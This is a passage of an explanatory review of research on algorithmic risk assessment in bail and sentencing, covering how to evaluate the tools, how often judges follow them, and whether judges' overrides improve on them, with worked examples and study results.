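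Such a range can be too wide to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released or that every one would have misbehaved. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

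Even if researchers knew every outcome, they might not be able to tell whether an override was a mistake, because the judge may have had goals other than accurate prediction. This is the *omitted payoff problem*. For example, a judge might release a mother with a high risk score because jail would leave nobody to look after her children. If she then misses court, researchers will record an error, even though the judge may have foreseen the risk and accepted it.

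Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, note that judges may also care about racial inequity, or care more about violent crime than other crime. Researchers can check whether an algorithm would do better on these other aims too. In the paper's simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. Violent crime also fell, and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail could fall too, so neither aim seems to explain the judges' worse results. But researchers can run this check only for aims they have thought of and can measure, and court data rarely record, for example, who looks after a defendant's children.

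### Randomising what the judge sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around the missing outcomes by measuring only the difference that a recommendation makes. In their design, the tool makes a recommendation in every case, but the judge sees it only in a randomly selected subset. Because the judge still makes every decision, the experiment is possible even where the law forbids machines from deciding cases.

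Imai and colleagues describe how Dane County decided in which cases the judge would receive the printout. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the printout if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

Suppose that an invented trial of this kind, with 1,000 defendants in each group, produces these results:

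| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

The second row contains the false negatives, which fall by 20. The third row includes the false positives, people who got cash bail and would have behaved well without it, but nobody can identify them.

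Let *G* be the number of people in each group who would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows *G*, but because chance decided who went into which group, it should be the same in both, apart from sampling error. Everyone counted in *G* either got a signature bond and behaved well, or got cash bail needlessly. Therefore

false positives = G − (people who got a signature bond and behaved well)

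There are G − 600 false positives without the recommendation and G − 610 with it. Subtracting one from the other gives

(G − 610) − (G − 600) = −10

and the unknown *G* cancels. The recommendation prevented 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, or 30 errors in total. If *G* is 700, errors fell from 250 to 220. If it is 800, they fell from 350 to 320. The trial can't determine which, but the improvement is the same. For unequal costs, the 10 false positives count for ℓ each, so the saving is 20 + 10ℓ.

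D'Amour points out that evaluators can calculate this result from how many people each group released and how many of those people misbehaved, which they often record already. In the invented trial, the judge with the recommendation released 10 fewer people and had 20 fewer failures. If both kinds of error count equally, the change in errors is twice the change in failures minus the change in releases, or −40 + 10 = −30.

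Besides random assignment, the calculation relies on two assumptions. First, the recommendation must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would be violated if a judge told a defendant that the tool had rated him high-risk, because the warning might frighten him into coming to court. Second, seeing the recommendation in one case must not affect decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this more plausible by using only each person's first case in the study. But a judge who has seen hundreds of printouts may still start to apply the tool's scoring from memory when there is no printout, and the trial would then understate the tool's effect.

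The design has other limits:

- A result of zero is ambiguous. It could come from a judge who ignores the recommendation or from one whom it helps and misleads equally often. Researchers can learn a little more by repeating the calculation separately for cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, since they know the recommendation in both groups. Even then, they can't say whether a particular override was right when it led to cash bail.
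- The trial gives only a range for how well the tool would do alone. If the judge imposes cash bail on 100 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, the tool might make anywhere from 100 fewer errors than the judge on those cases to 100 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining outcomes from both groups, and it is narrowest when the judge and the tool mostly agree.
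- The method looks only at what would happen on a signature bond. It counts cash bail as correct for someone who would miss court either way, even though the bail achieves nothing. To separate such people from those whom bail would deter, Imai and colleagues had to make stronger assumptions.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

Most courts have never run such a trial. Angelova and colleagues developed a method for courts where every judge already sees the algorithm's advice. The method compares a judge's final decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone.

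Angelova and colleagues compare each judge's failure rate with the algorithm's at the judge's own release rate, because a judge who releases only the safest tenth of defendants will see few failures whatever her skill. A judge who ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does, and overrides it only to release fewer people, will get the same results as the algorithm at that rate. Any remaining difference comes from disagreement about which defendants are riskier.

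With invented numbers, the method goes like this:

1. Record the judge's results. Suppose that she releases 80% of her defendants, and 20% of those miss court or face a new arrest.
2. Find the risk score at which the algorithm would also release 80%, by releasing everyone at or below it.
3. Estimate how many of the people at or below that score would misbehave if the court released them all. Some of them are in jail, so researchers can't count this directly.
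4. Subtract the algorithm's estimated rate from the judge's.

The third step, the hard one, relies on how the court assigns cases. Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some judges were more lenient. Suppose that, among defendants at or below the cutoff, judges who release 85% see 14% of the people they release misbehave, and judges who release 95% see 16%. A straight line through these points reaches 17% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the algorithm because it would release all of these defendants. The judge's rate of 20% is three points higher, so her overrides made things worse.

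The direction of this comparison's result doesn't depend on ℓ. The judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, so each extra person who misbehaves after release has taken the place of someone who would have behaved well and is now in jail. Whichever of the two makes more false negatives therefore makes equally many more false positives, and performs worse however the two errors are weighted.

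The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, because no observed judge releases everyone at every cutoff. If the last few people whom even lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than the rest, a straight line will make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues tried curved lines, and also tried stopping at the most lenient judge and allowing for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants. The results were similar. The line also doesn't have to extend as far when lenient judges already release nearly everyone below the cutoff.

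The other main assumption is that judges have a single aim. This is reasonable in this city, where the law permits bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A judge might still care more about new crimes than missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues also analyzed each outcome separately and again got similar results. They caution that the method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims. In a case like *Loomis*, for example, the judge may also aim to punish.

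Researchers can't use this method to grade individual overrides, and it is a poor guide to individual judges because many handled too few cases for a reliable score. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm, after correcting for chance variation. The method also can't show whether the advice helped, because every judge in the comparison had access to the algorithm's recommendation. A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still be doing better than she would have without it.

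## Do judges follow algorithmic risk scores?

Judges follow risk scores part of the time. In the most closely studied courts, recommendations changed some decisions, but judges overrode a large share of the recommendations. The strongest evidence comes from the Dane County trial, which randomly selected the cases that came with a recommendation. Studies of Kentucky and Virginia cover many more cases, but they rely on policy changes, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort the results.

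### Agreement with a recommendation the judge never saw

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 people, around 40% of the cases in the Dane County trial. Because the tool made a recommendation in every case, the researchers could compare it with the judge's decision in both groups. In a 2024 draft, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
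|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it, probably because judges and formulas both use information such as long criminal records. When the judge had the printout, agreement rose to 75.5%. The recommendation therefore increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 points to more than 9.

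In the trial, the judge overrode 24.5% of the tool's recommendations. Two summaries of the trial give different figures: the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reports 70% agreement with the tool, and The Good Men Project, an online magazine, reports that the judge rejected 30% of the recommendations. Both figures are close to the results for cases in which the judge had no recommendation.

The printout had almost no effect on how many people got cash bail. The judge gave 705 signature bonds with the printout and 705 without it, but to different kinds of people. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it, so the judge still rejected nearly half of those recommendations after seeing them. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge gave one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it.

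These opposite movements probably explain why Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in the same trial. They saw hints that it made the judge more lenient toward women at every risk level and stricter toward men with high scores. It had little effect on racial differences. Only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, so the result for women is tentative.

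It is unclear how many judges took part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases in both groups, and The Good Men Project also describes a single judge. But the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* and the trial's final report both refer to "Commissioners" in the plural. If one person made all 1,891 decisions, the 5.6 points reflect that person's habits, and another judge might have reacted quite differently.

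The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had access to the recommendation whenever the judge did, so some of the effect may have come through their arguments. For example, a defence lawyer might have pressed harder for a signature bond if the score was low. The trial measures the effect of giving the printout to the judge and both lawyers, as a county would in practice, but it can't isolate the judge's own response to the score.

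### Different decisions, same outcomes

The trial's final report, which Danser and colleagues delivered in January 2024, covers all 30 months of cases and follows people for two years. It confirms that the printout had a modest effect on decisions. One of its tables covers people who, like the shoplifter, scored 5 for new criminal arrest, which under the county's rule always leads to a recommendation of cash bail:

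| Decision for people with a score of 5 | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The shoplifter's chance of a signature bond was about 13 percentage points lower if his case number was even and the judge received the printout. Most of the people who lost a signature bond seem to have got a low cash bail instead. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report, also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the judge had the printout. Defendants may value that consistency, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right.

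In the final data, 28% of people in the printout group had a new crime on record before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA is weak at sorting risk in Dane County, and bail decisions may have little effect on how people behave. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision, for example by missing court on a signature bond but turning up if they had money at stake. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime by changing bail decisions. It could still have spared people needless cash bail and time in jail, but the printout didn't do so.

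The judge's accuracy did not improve either. With new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, false positives or false negatives, and they describe these estimates as relatively precise.

### The formula without the judge

The judge overrode many of the PSA's recommendations, but the evidence suggests that the county would not have done better by following them automatically. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the recommendations alone would have produced substantially more false positives for new crime than the judge did. The difference in false negatives was not generally significant. In their 2024 draft, they also report that the PSA alone made significantly more errors overall than the judge when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent crime.

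How much this matters depends on how bad a county considers each of the two errors. For new crime, the data favour the judge if the county considers needless cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Many counties would probably consider a new crime worse, and for them the data don't show whether the judge or the PSA alone does better. But the researchers tried weights from a hundredth to a hundred, and the data never favoured the PSA alone.

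The researchers also looked for the kinds of cases in which seeing the recommendation would help the judge. The best rule they found was to show it only for people who had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both six-point scales. Even this rule would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with a language model, Meta's Llama 3, which they asked to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and produced more false positives in every group they examined. This is weak evidence about what current AI could do, because Llama 3, a 2024 model, is far weaker than the models of late 2026. It also had only the facts that go into the PSA, whereas the judge had the police officer's account and could listen to the lawyers.

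### Kentucky: a recommendation with no new information

Courts usually introduce risk scores, which are predictions, together with recommendations, which advise judges what to do. Kentucky did not, so Albright (2025) could study the effect of the recommendation separately in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

By 2011, Kentucky's courts had a points-based tool that rated people as low, moderate or high risk. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival at the jail, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the case and could mention the risk level. The judge decided on bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money from people at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for high-risk cases. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight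 risk".

The legislature was asking for a big change. Judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases, but about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk. On the tool's scale of 0 to 24, release without money bail was recommended for everyone who scored below 14. The cutoff would have had to be about 4 to match the judges' existing practice. The risk scores were the same before and after the law, so the cutoff reflected what legislators wanted.

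Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk people whom judges released without money bail rose from 31% to 46%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk people. Under the same law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because this change could have affected the mix of people in court.

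Another complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some might have ignored before. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the law, people just on the low side were 7.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just on the moderate side. After the law, the gap was 9.9 points. From the ratio of the two, Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases.

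Comparing people on either side of the border between moderate and high risk shows the effect on marginal cases. People with risk scores of 13 and 14 are nearly alike, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Being on the moderate side raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. The recommendation therefore added 6.2 percentage points, or as little as 4.6 after an adjustment for judges who had ignored the risk level. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%. The 50% increase reported in an earlier version of the paper is out of date.

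### Cover for mistakes

A judge who already knows that someone is at moderate risk learns nothing about that person from a recommendation to release everyone at moderate risk. So if recommendations work only by informing judges, Kentucky's should have done nothing. Albright suggests that it changed the cost of a mistake. In the paper's model, a judge demands money bail when

p_m × c_m > p_d × c_d

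Here p_m is the chance that the person will misbehave if released without money bail, and c_m is the blame the judge will then face. p_d is the chance that money bail will keep the person in jail, and c_d is how bad it is for the judge to have jailed someone. Suppose that p_m is 20%, c_m is 10, p_d is 50% and c_d is 3. The left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it, and c_m might fall to 7. The left side is then 1.4, so the judge releases the person without money bail, although the risk hasn't changed.

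The most persuasive support comes from the easiest cases, those of people charged only with a misdemeanor who had no risk points. The label "low risk" could hardly have surprised a judge who had just heard that the person had no record. Yet the share who avoided money bail rose in this group too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them, but it doesn't prove that concern about blame was the reason. The same pattern would appear if judges wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes, such as New York City judges saying in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

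Judges varied in how they responded. Albright (2024), the earlier version, also finds that Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk avoided money bail at similar rates before the law took effect. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the share avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

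Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and when Albright let the response vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A uniform recommendation can therefore widen a racial gap across a state even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. The 2025 version leaves this analysis out of its main text.

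The effects of the Kentucky law may also have faded. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges drifted back toward their old habits.

### Virginia: judges who make allowances for youth

Virginia introduced risk assessment at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to steer low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies away from prison and jail. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). In response to the scores, judges gave longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. But they often departed from the recommendations, and the scores' influence weakened over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear reduction in reoffending.

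When judges departed from the scores, they were especially lenient toward young defendants, although young people reoffend more often and the tool gave them higher scores for that reason. The PSA also gives the 21-year-old shoplifter two points for his age. At sentencing, though, courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less blameworthy. A judge who overrides a high score for this reason may still agree with the prediction.

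Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had fully complied with the tool, and found that young defendants would have been much more likely to go to prison or jail relative to older ones. The judges' discretion therefore weakened the tool's effect and protected a group the law has traditionally favoured.

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled existing studies of risk assessment tools to estimate their average effect across many places. They report that the odds of incarceration and other restrictive placements fell by 37% with the tools (an odds ratio of 0.63). The odds are the number of people incarcerated for each person who is not. If half of defendants went to jail before, about 39% would afterwards. For reoffending, the odds ratio was 0.85, which would reduce a rate of 30% to about 27%.

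Both results suggest that the tools help, but the evidence is weak. The meta-analysis came out before the Dane County trial reported results, and Imai and colleagues believe that theirs was the first real-world randomized trial of giving judges algorithmic risk scores. Places that adopt a risk tool often make other reforms at the same time. Around the time of the trial, Dane County shortened the time between arrest and first hearing, sent more text reminders of court dates and used more citations in place of arrests. A researcher who compared the county before and after the PSA could easily have mistaken the effects of the text messages for effects of the tool.

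### What people do with scores in the laboratory

*Disparate Interactions* (2019), by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, tested laypeople on old cases with known outcomes. Online participants predicted the behaviour of real defendants from short profiles, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score made better predictions than those who didn't, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. Participants also judged their own accuracy and the algorithm's poorly. The scores influenced them unevenly, raising their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowering them for white defendants.

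Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi found a smaller influence in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), where machine advice only slightly changed laypeople's predictions about cases from the COMPAS tool. Participants didn't follow the advice more when they learned after each case whether it had been right, or when the researchers paid them for accuracy, but they did when paid to follow it. That fits the Kentucky results, where the reasons for following the advice changed while the information stayed the same.

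In Green and Chen's experiment, people did worse than the algorithm, while the judge in Dane County seems to have done better. One likely reason is that the judge could learn things the algorithm could not, such as that a defendant missed a court date because of a hospital stay. The participants in the experiment had little beyond a few recorded facts, most of which the algorithm could also use, so they had few good reasons to override it. The comparison is loose because the algorithms and the ways of measuring errors also differed. Still, an experiment that withholds such information removes much of the reason for having a reviewer, and its results probably make human review look worse than it is.

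Laboratory participants also have to engage with the score because it is part of the task, whereas a judge doesn't have to look at it. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed American criminal courts for *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) and found a gap between how officials said the tools would work and how people used them. Judges and prosecutors often ignored the scores. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes similar resistance among judges to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. Such observations can't establish how common this behaviour is, but they could explain weak effects in court data, because some judges who received a score may never have considered it.

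### Do courts rely too much on the scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that courts show little sign of over-reliance. The field studies support this conclusion if over-reliance means approving whatever the algorithm recommends. The Dane County judge refused nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. In Kentucky, even after judges became more lenient, they still required money bail from roughly half of the people recommended for release without it under state law.

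But a judge who often overrides the tool can still follow it when it is wrong. In the interim data from Dane County, the printout increased the number of decisions that agreed with the tool by about 53. If the printout had no effect on the number of errors, it must have changed about as many decisions for the worse as for the better. The changes for the worse would include cases of over-reliance, which the average effect would hide. The data are too imprecise to estimate how many there were.

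Kentucky is harder to reconcile with the review's conclusion. Judges there changed thousands of decisions after a recommendation that gave most of them no new facts about the defendant. This suggests that judges would be vulnerable to a bad recommendation, but it doesn't prove over-reliance, because Albright didn't test whether the additional releases were mistakes, and many of the earlier demands for money may have been needless. Under Albright's theory, judges would have become harsher if the legislature had used the same scores to recommend money bail for everyone above 2 points, because releasing someone against the recommendation would have exposed the judges to more blame.

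An older study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl comes closer to a direct test. It examined sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a worksheet, in cases where someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Albright recounts that recommendations that were too high or too low because of these mistakes affected some of the sentences judges imposed, even though the guidelines were advisory and the judges had the rest of the case in front of them.

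## Are judges right when they override the algorithm?

Most bail judges studied in a large mid-Atlantic US city would have done better to follow the algorithm that advised them. Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges with the algorithm, holding each judge's release rate fixed. The judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the people they released by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and 10% did better. The 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper, and the abstract of the 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90% and 10% figures.

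### Which overrides went wrong

The city has given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases.

Judges there usually decide before the hearing, from a written report. It contains the scores, the defendant's criminal record, charges and address, and sometimes a note from a court officer, for example that the defendant may threaten a witness. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video from the jail, and the prosecutor is almost never present. Most of the judges' private information was therefore on paper, and the researchers could read it too.

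The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The working paper's averages allow a rough estimate of how many of these overrides were right, counting all errors equally. Per 1,000 cases, it comes out like this:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 845 | 101 | about 10 | about 91 |
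| Detain | 155 | 84 | about 60 | about 24 |

On these figures, only about 38% of overrides were right, well short of the half that judges needed to break even. Most of the mistakes were harsh overrides, in which judges jailed someone whom the algorithm would have released. Only about one in ten of those people would have misbehaved if released. When judges instead released someone against the algorithm's advice, the person stayed out of trouble about seven times in ten.

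The estimate for harsh overrides is uncertain because nobody saw how the jailed people would have behaved if released. Within the margin of error, anywhere from almost none to about 23 of the 101 could have been correct. Even if 23 were, fewer than half of all overrides would be correct.

The judges' decisions included about 14 more false negatives and 31 more false positives per 1,000 cases than the algorithm's recommendations. So a county would have reason to prefer the algorithm whether it cared mainly about crime or about needless jailing.

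### Did judges do worse than chance?

The working paper also reports that 69% of judges did worse than a random release rule, meaning they could have lowered misconduct by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, while the researchers estimate that 14.7% would have done so if the court had released everyone.

This finding is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Taken literally, the two percentages imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have misbehaved, so the judges were jailing the safer defendants, which is hard to believe of experienced judges who could see the risk scores. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true figure were 15.7%, the judges would have done about as well as chance. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points.

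The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm depends less on guesses about jailed defendants, because lenient judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for the few defendants even the most lenient judges detained, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

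The researchers split the 62 judges into two groups to find out what distinguished the good ones. The stronger group had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, and the weaker group had rates 3.5 points above. The stronger group is larger than the 10% in the headline because it includes every judge the researchers could not classify as worse than the algorithm with at least 90% confidence. Some of its members may therefore be no better than the algorithm.

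Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so the differences between judges were not just luck. For each point by which the first half predicted that a judge would exceed the algorithm's misconduct rate, the judge exceeded it by 0.69 points in the second half.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. To isolate the effect of information the algorithm didn't have, the researchers built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. They then compared each judge's actual decisions with the model's predictions. The stronger judges did better than their models, so whatever else they were taking into account seems to have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and would have improved by applying their own usual response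 to those facts and ignoring everything else about the case.

The written reports show some of the signals that misled weaker judges. These judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whom a court officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, which does predict misconduct.

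Weaker judges also let one defendant's case affect their decisions about others. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released him, and his arrest was almost no help in predicting what the next defendant would do. Yet over the following four shifts, release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among weaker judges and did not fall among stronger ones. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges were reacting emotionally rather than learning from the case.

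In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to require bail, and less to race. At the same risk score, the stronger judges were also 9.9 percentage points less likely than the others to set money bail and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If supervision or drug treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges may have done well because they chose better conditions of release, rather than because they were better at predicting who would misbehave.

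Angelova and colleagues tested eight characteristics of judges, including experience, political party and whether the judge had a law degree. Only a background in law enforcement had a statistically significant link to performance. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, and the researchers suggest that police work may train people to decide fast without considering alternatives. But with eight tests, at least one characteristic would look significant about a third of the time even if none mattered. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would therefore have trouble identifying them from their backgrounds.

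### New York: two estimates of judges' mistakes

Judges in New York City also seem to have a lot of room to improve. In the published version of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" is a loose label here, since the main outcome is failure to appear in court.

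The mid-Atlantic judges could have cut misconduct by about 15% by following the algorithm's ranking while releasing the same share of defendants. Part of the gap between this and the New York estimate could come from the tools, because the New York algorithm used machine learning and the mid-Atlantic one is a points sheet. But when Angelova and colleagues built the same type of machine-learning model for their city, it lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points, which would bring the cut to about 18%. Both estimates are for a court in which the algorithm decides whom to release, rather than advising judges.

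Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes a more cautious approach to the New York judges. He estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. His test identifies decisions that a judge's private information or unusual priorities can't easily explain. Suppose a judge releases defendants from one group, 30% of whom misbehave, and jails defendants from another group, at most 20% of whom would have misbehaved if released. She could reduce misconduct without jailing more people by jailing some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second. Unless she has a reason unrelated to risk for treating the groups differently, she has misjudged their risk.

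The 20% is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city. A judge whose decisions vary with her mood will predict less well than an algorithm, but her errors may not be consistent enough for Rambachan's test to detect. He also finds that letting an algorithm make only the decisions in which judges make systematic mistakes would improve on the current system.

### Similar cases, different judges

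If judges add noise to their decisions, similar defendants should get different results. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which costs nothing up front, and a bond with a cash amount. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

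The paper also reports that a short decision tree, a flowchart of at most five yes-or-no questions, could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. This figure overstates how predictable the magistrates are, because the researchers first excluded the roughly 18% of cases that none of their best trees could explain. With those cases included, the best tree for each magistrate matched between roughly 60% and 99% of decisions.

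The removed cases help show what a human reviewer adds. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and attributed every one to errors on forms, records from other counties, or details missing from the database. In one case, the defendant gave an excuse much like the shoplifter's hospital stay. He said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate gave him a personal bond.

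Manchanda and colleagues didn't examine what defendants did after release, so their study can't show which magistrates were right. But when two magistrates disagree about nearly half of similar cases, at least one of them must often be wrong, unless the cases differ in ways the database doesn't record.

### Parole officers who override upwards

One study of overrides outside the courtroom is more favourable to the humans. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined how closely parole officers in Georgia supervised people after prison. Officers received a recommendation for one of three levels of supervision, based on a risk score from 1 to 10, and could choose a different level. The main analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between levels.

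When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, police were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to arrest the person again within three years. More lenient overrides made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell (who works for the Georgia agency) conclude that officers can spot people who benefit from closer supervision.

The evidence for this is weak. Officers chose whom to override, and the study compares those people with others after adjusting for recorded differences. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick riskier people for strict supervision, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. Their own data cast doubt on this, because the people under stricter supervision were older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, though more for violence. Officers may have worried about how serious a new crime would be rather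 than how likely it was. Also, if strict supervision reduces crime for everybody, harsh overrides would appear to work even if officers assigned them at random.

### Why Dane County came out differently

In Dane County, the tool working alone did worse than the judge, which seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. The two studies differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
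|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | One, or possibly several |
| Tool | Built and tested on the city's own defendants | The PSA, built for use in many places |
| Cases in which the tool advises against release | 16%, for detention | About 36%, for cash bail |
| Judges' decisions | 83% released | About 75% given a signature bond |
| Outcome | Missed court or new arrest, combined | Missed court, new crime and violent crime, separately |
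| Judge's extra information | Mostly a written report | A police officer's account and arguments from lawyers |
| Release rate in the comparison | The same for judge and tool | Each at its own rate |
| Weight of each error | Doesn't change which side wins | Can change which side wins |

The most important difference is in the release rates. Dane County's rule recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, for about 11 more people in every 100. Suppose that the tool and the judge rank defendants equally well, and that each of those 11 people has a 40% chance of committing a new crime, about the rate in the PSA's top risk group in New Mexico. The tool's harsher advice would then prevent 4.4 false negatives but add 6.6 false positives, so it would make 2.2 more errors than the judge despite ranking defendants equally well. If the county considered a new crime twice as bad as needless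 cash bail, the tool's advice would be better than the judge's decisions.

The Dane County study tested a whole rule, including a severe cutoff chosen by local officials, while Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the algorithm ranks people. Both results could hold in the same court. A judge might rank defendants less accurately than the PSA and still make fewer errors than a rule that recommends cash bail too often. The method used in the mid-Atlantic study needs many judges with different release rates, so it could not have settled this in Dane County.

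The cutoff is probably only part of the explanation. The mid-Atlantic tool recommended release in about 84% of cases, almost exactly the rate at which judges released people, and the judges still made more errors of both kinds. That tool also seems to predict better than the PSA, which would make it harder for judges to improve on. Its scores closely track misconduct among released defendants, whereas the PSA's scores for missing court hardly distinguished people who missed court from those who didn't in Dane County.

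The Dane County judge also had more information. A lawyer could explain a missed court date, while mid-Atlantic judges had usually decided before anyone spoke. That should have helped, although the weaker mid-Atlantic judges show that extra information can also do harm.

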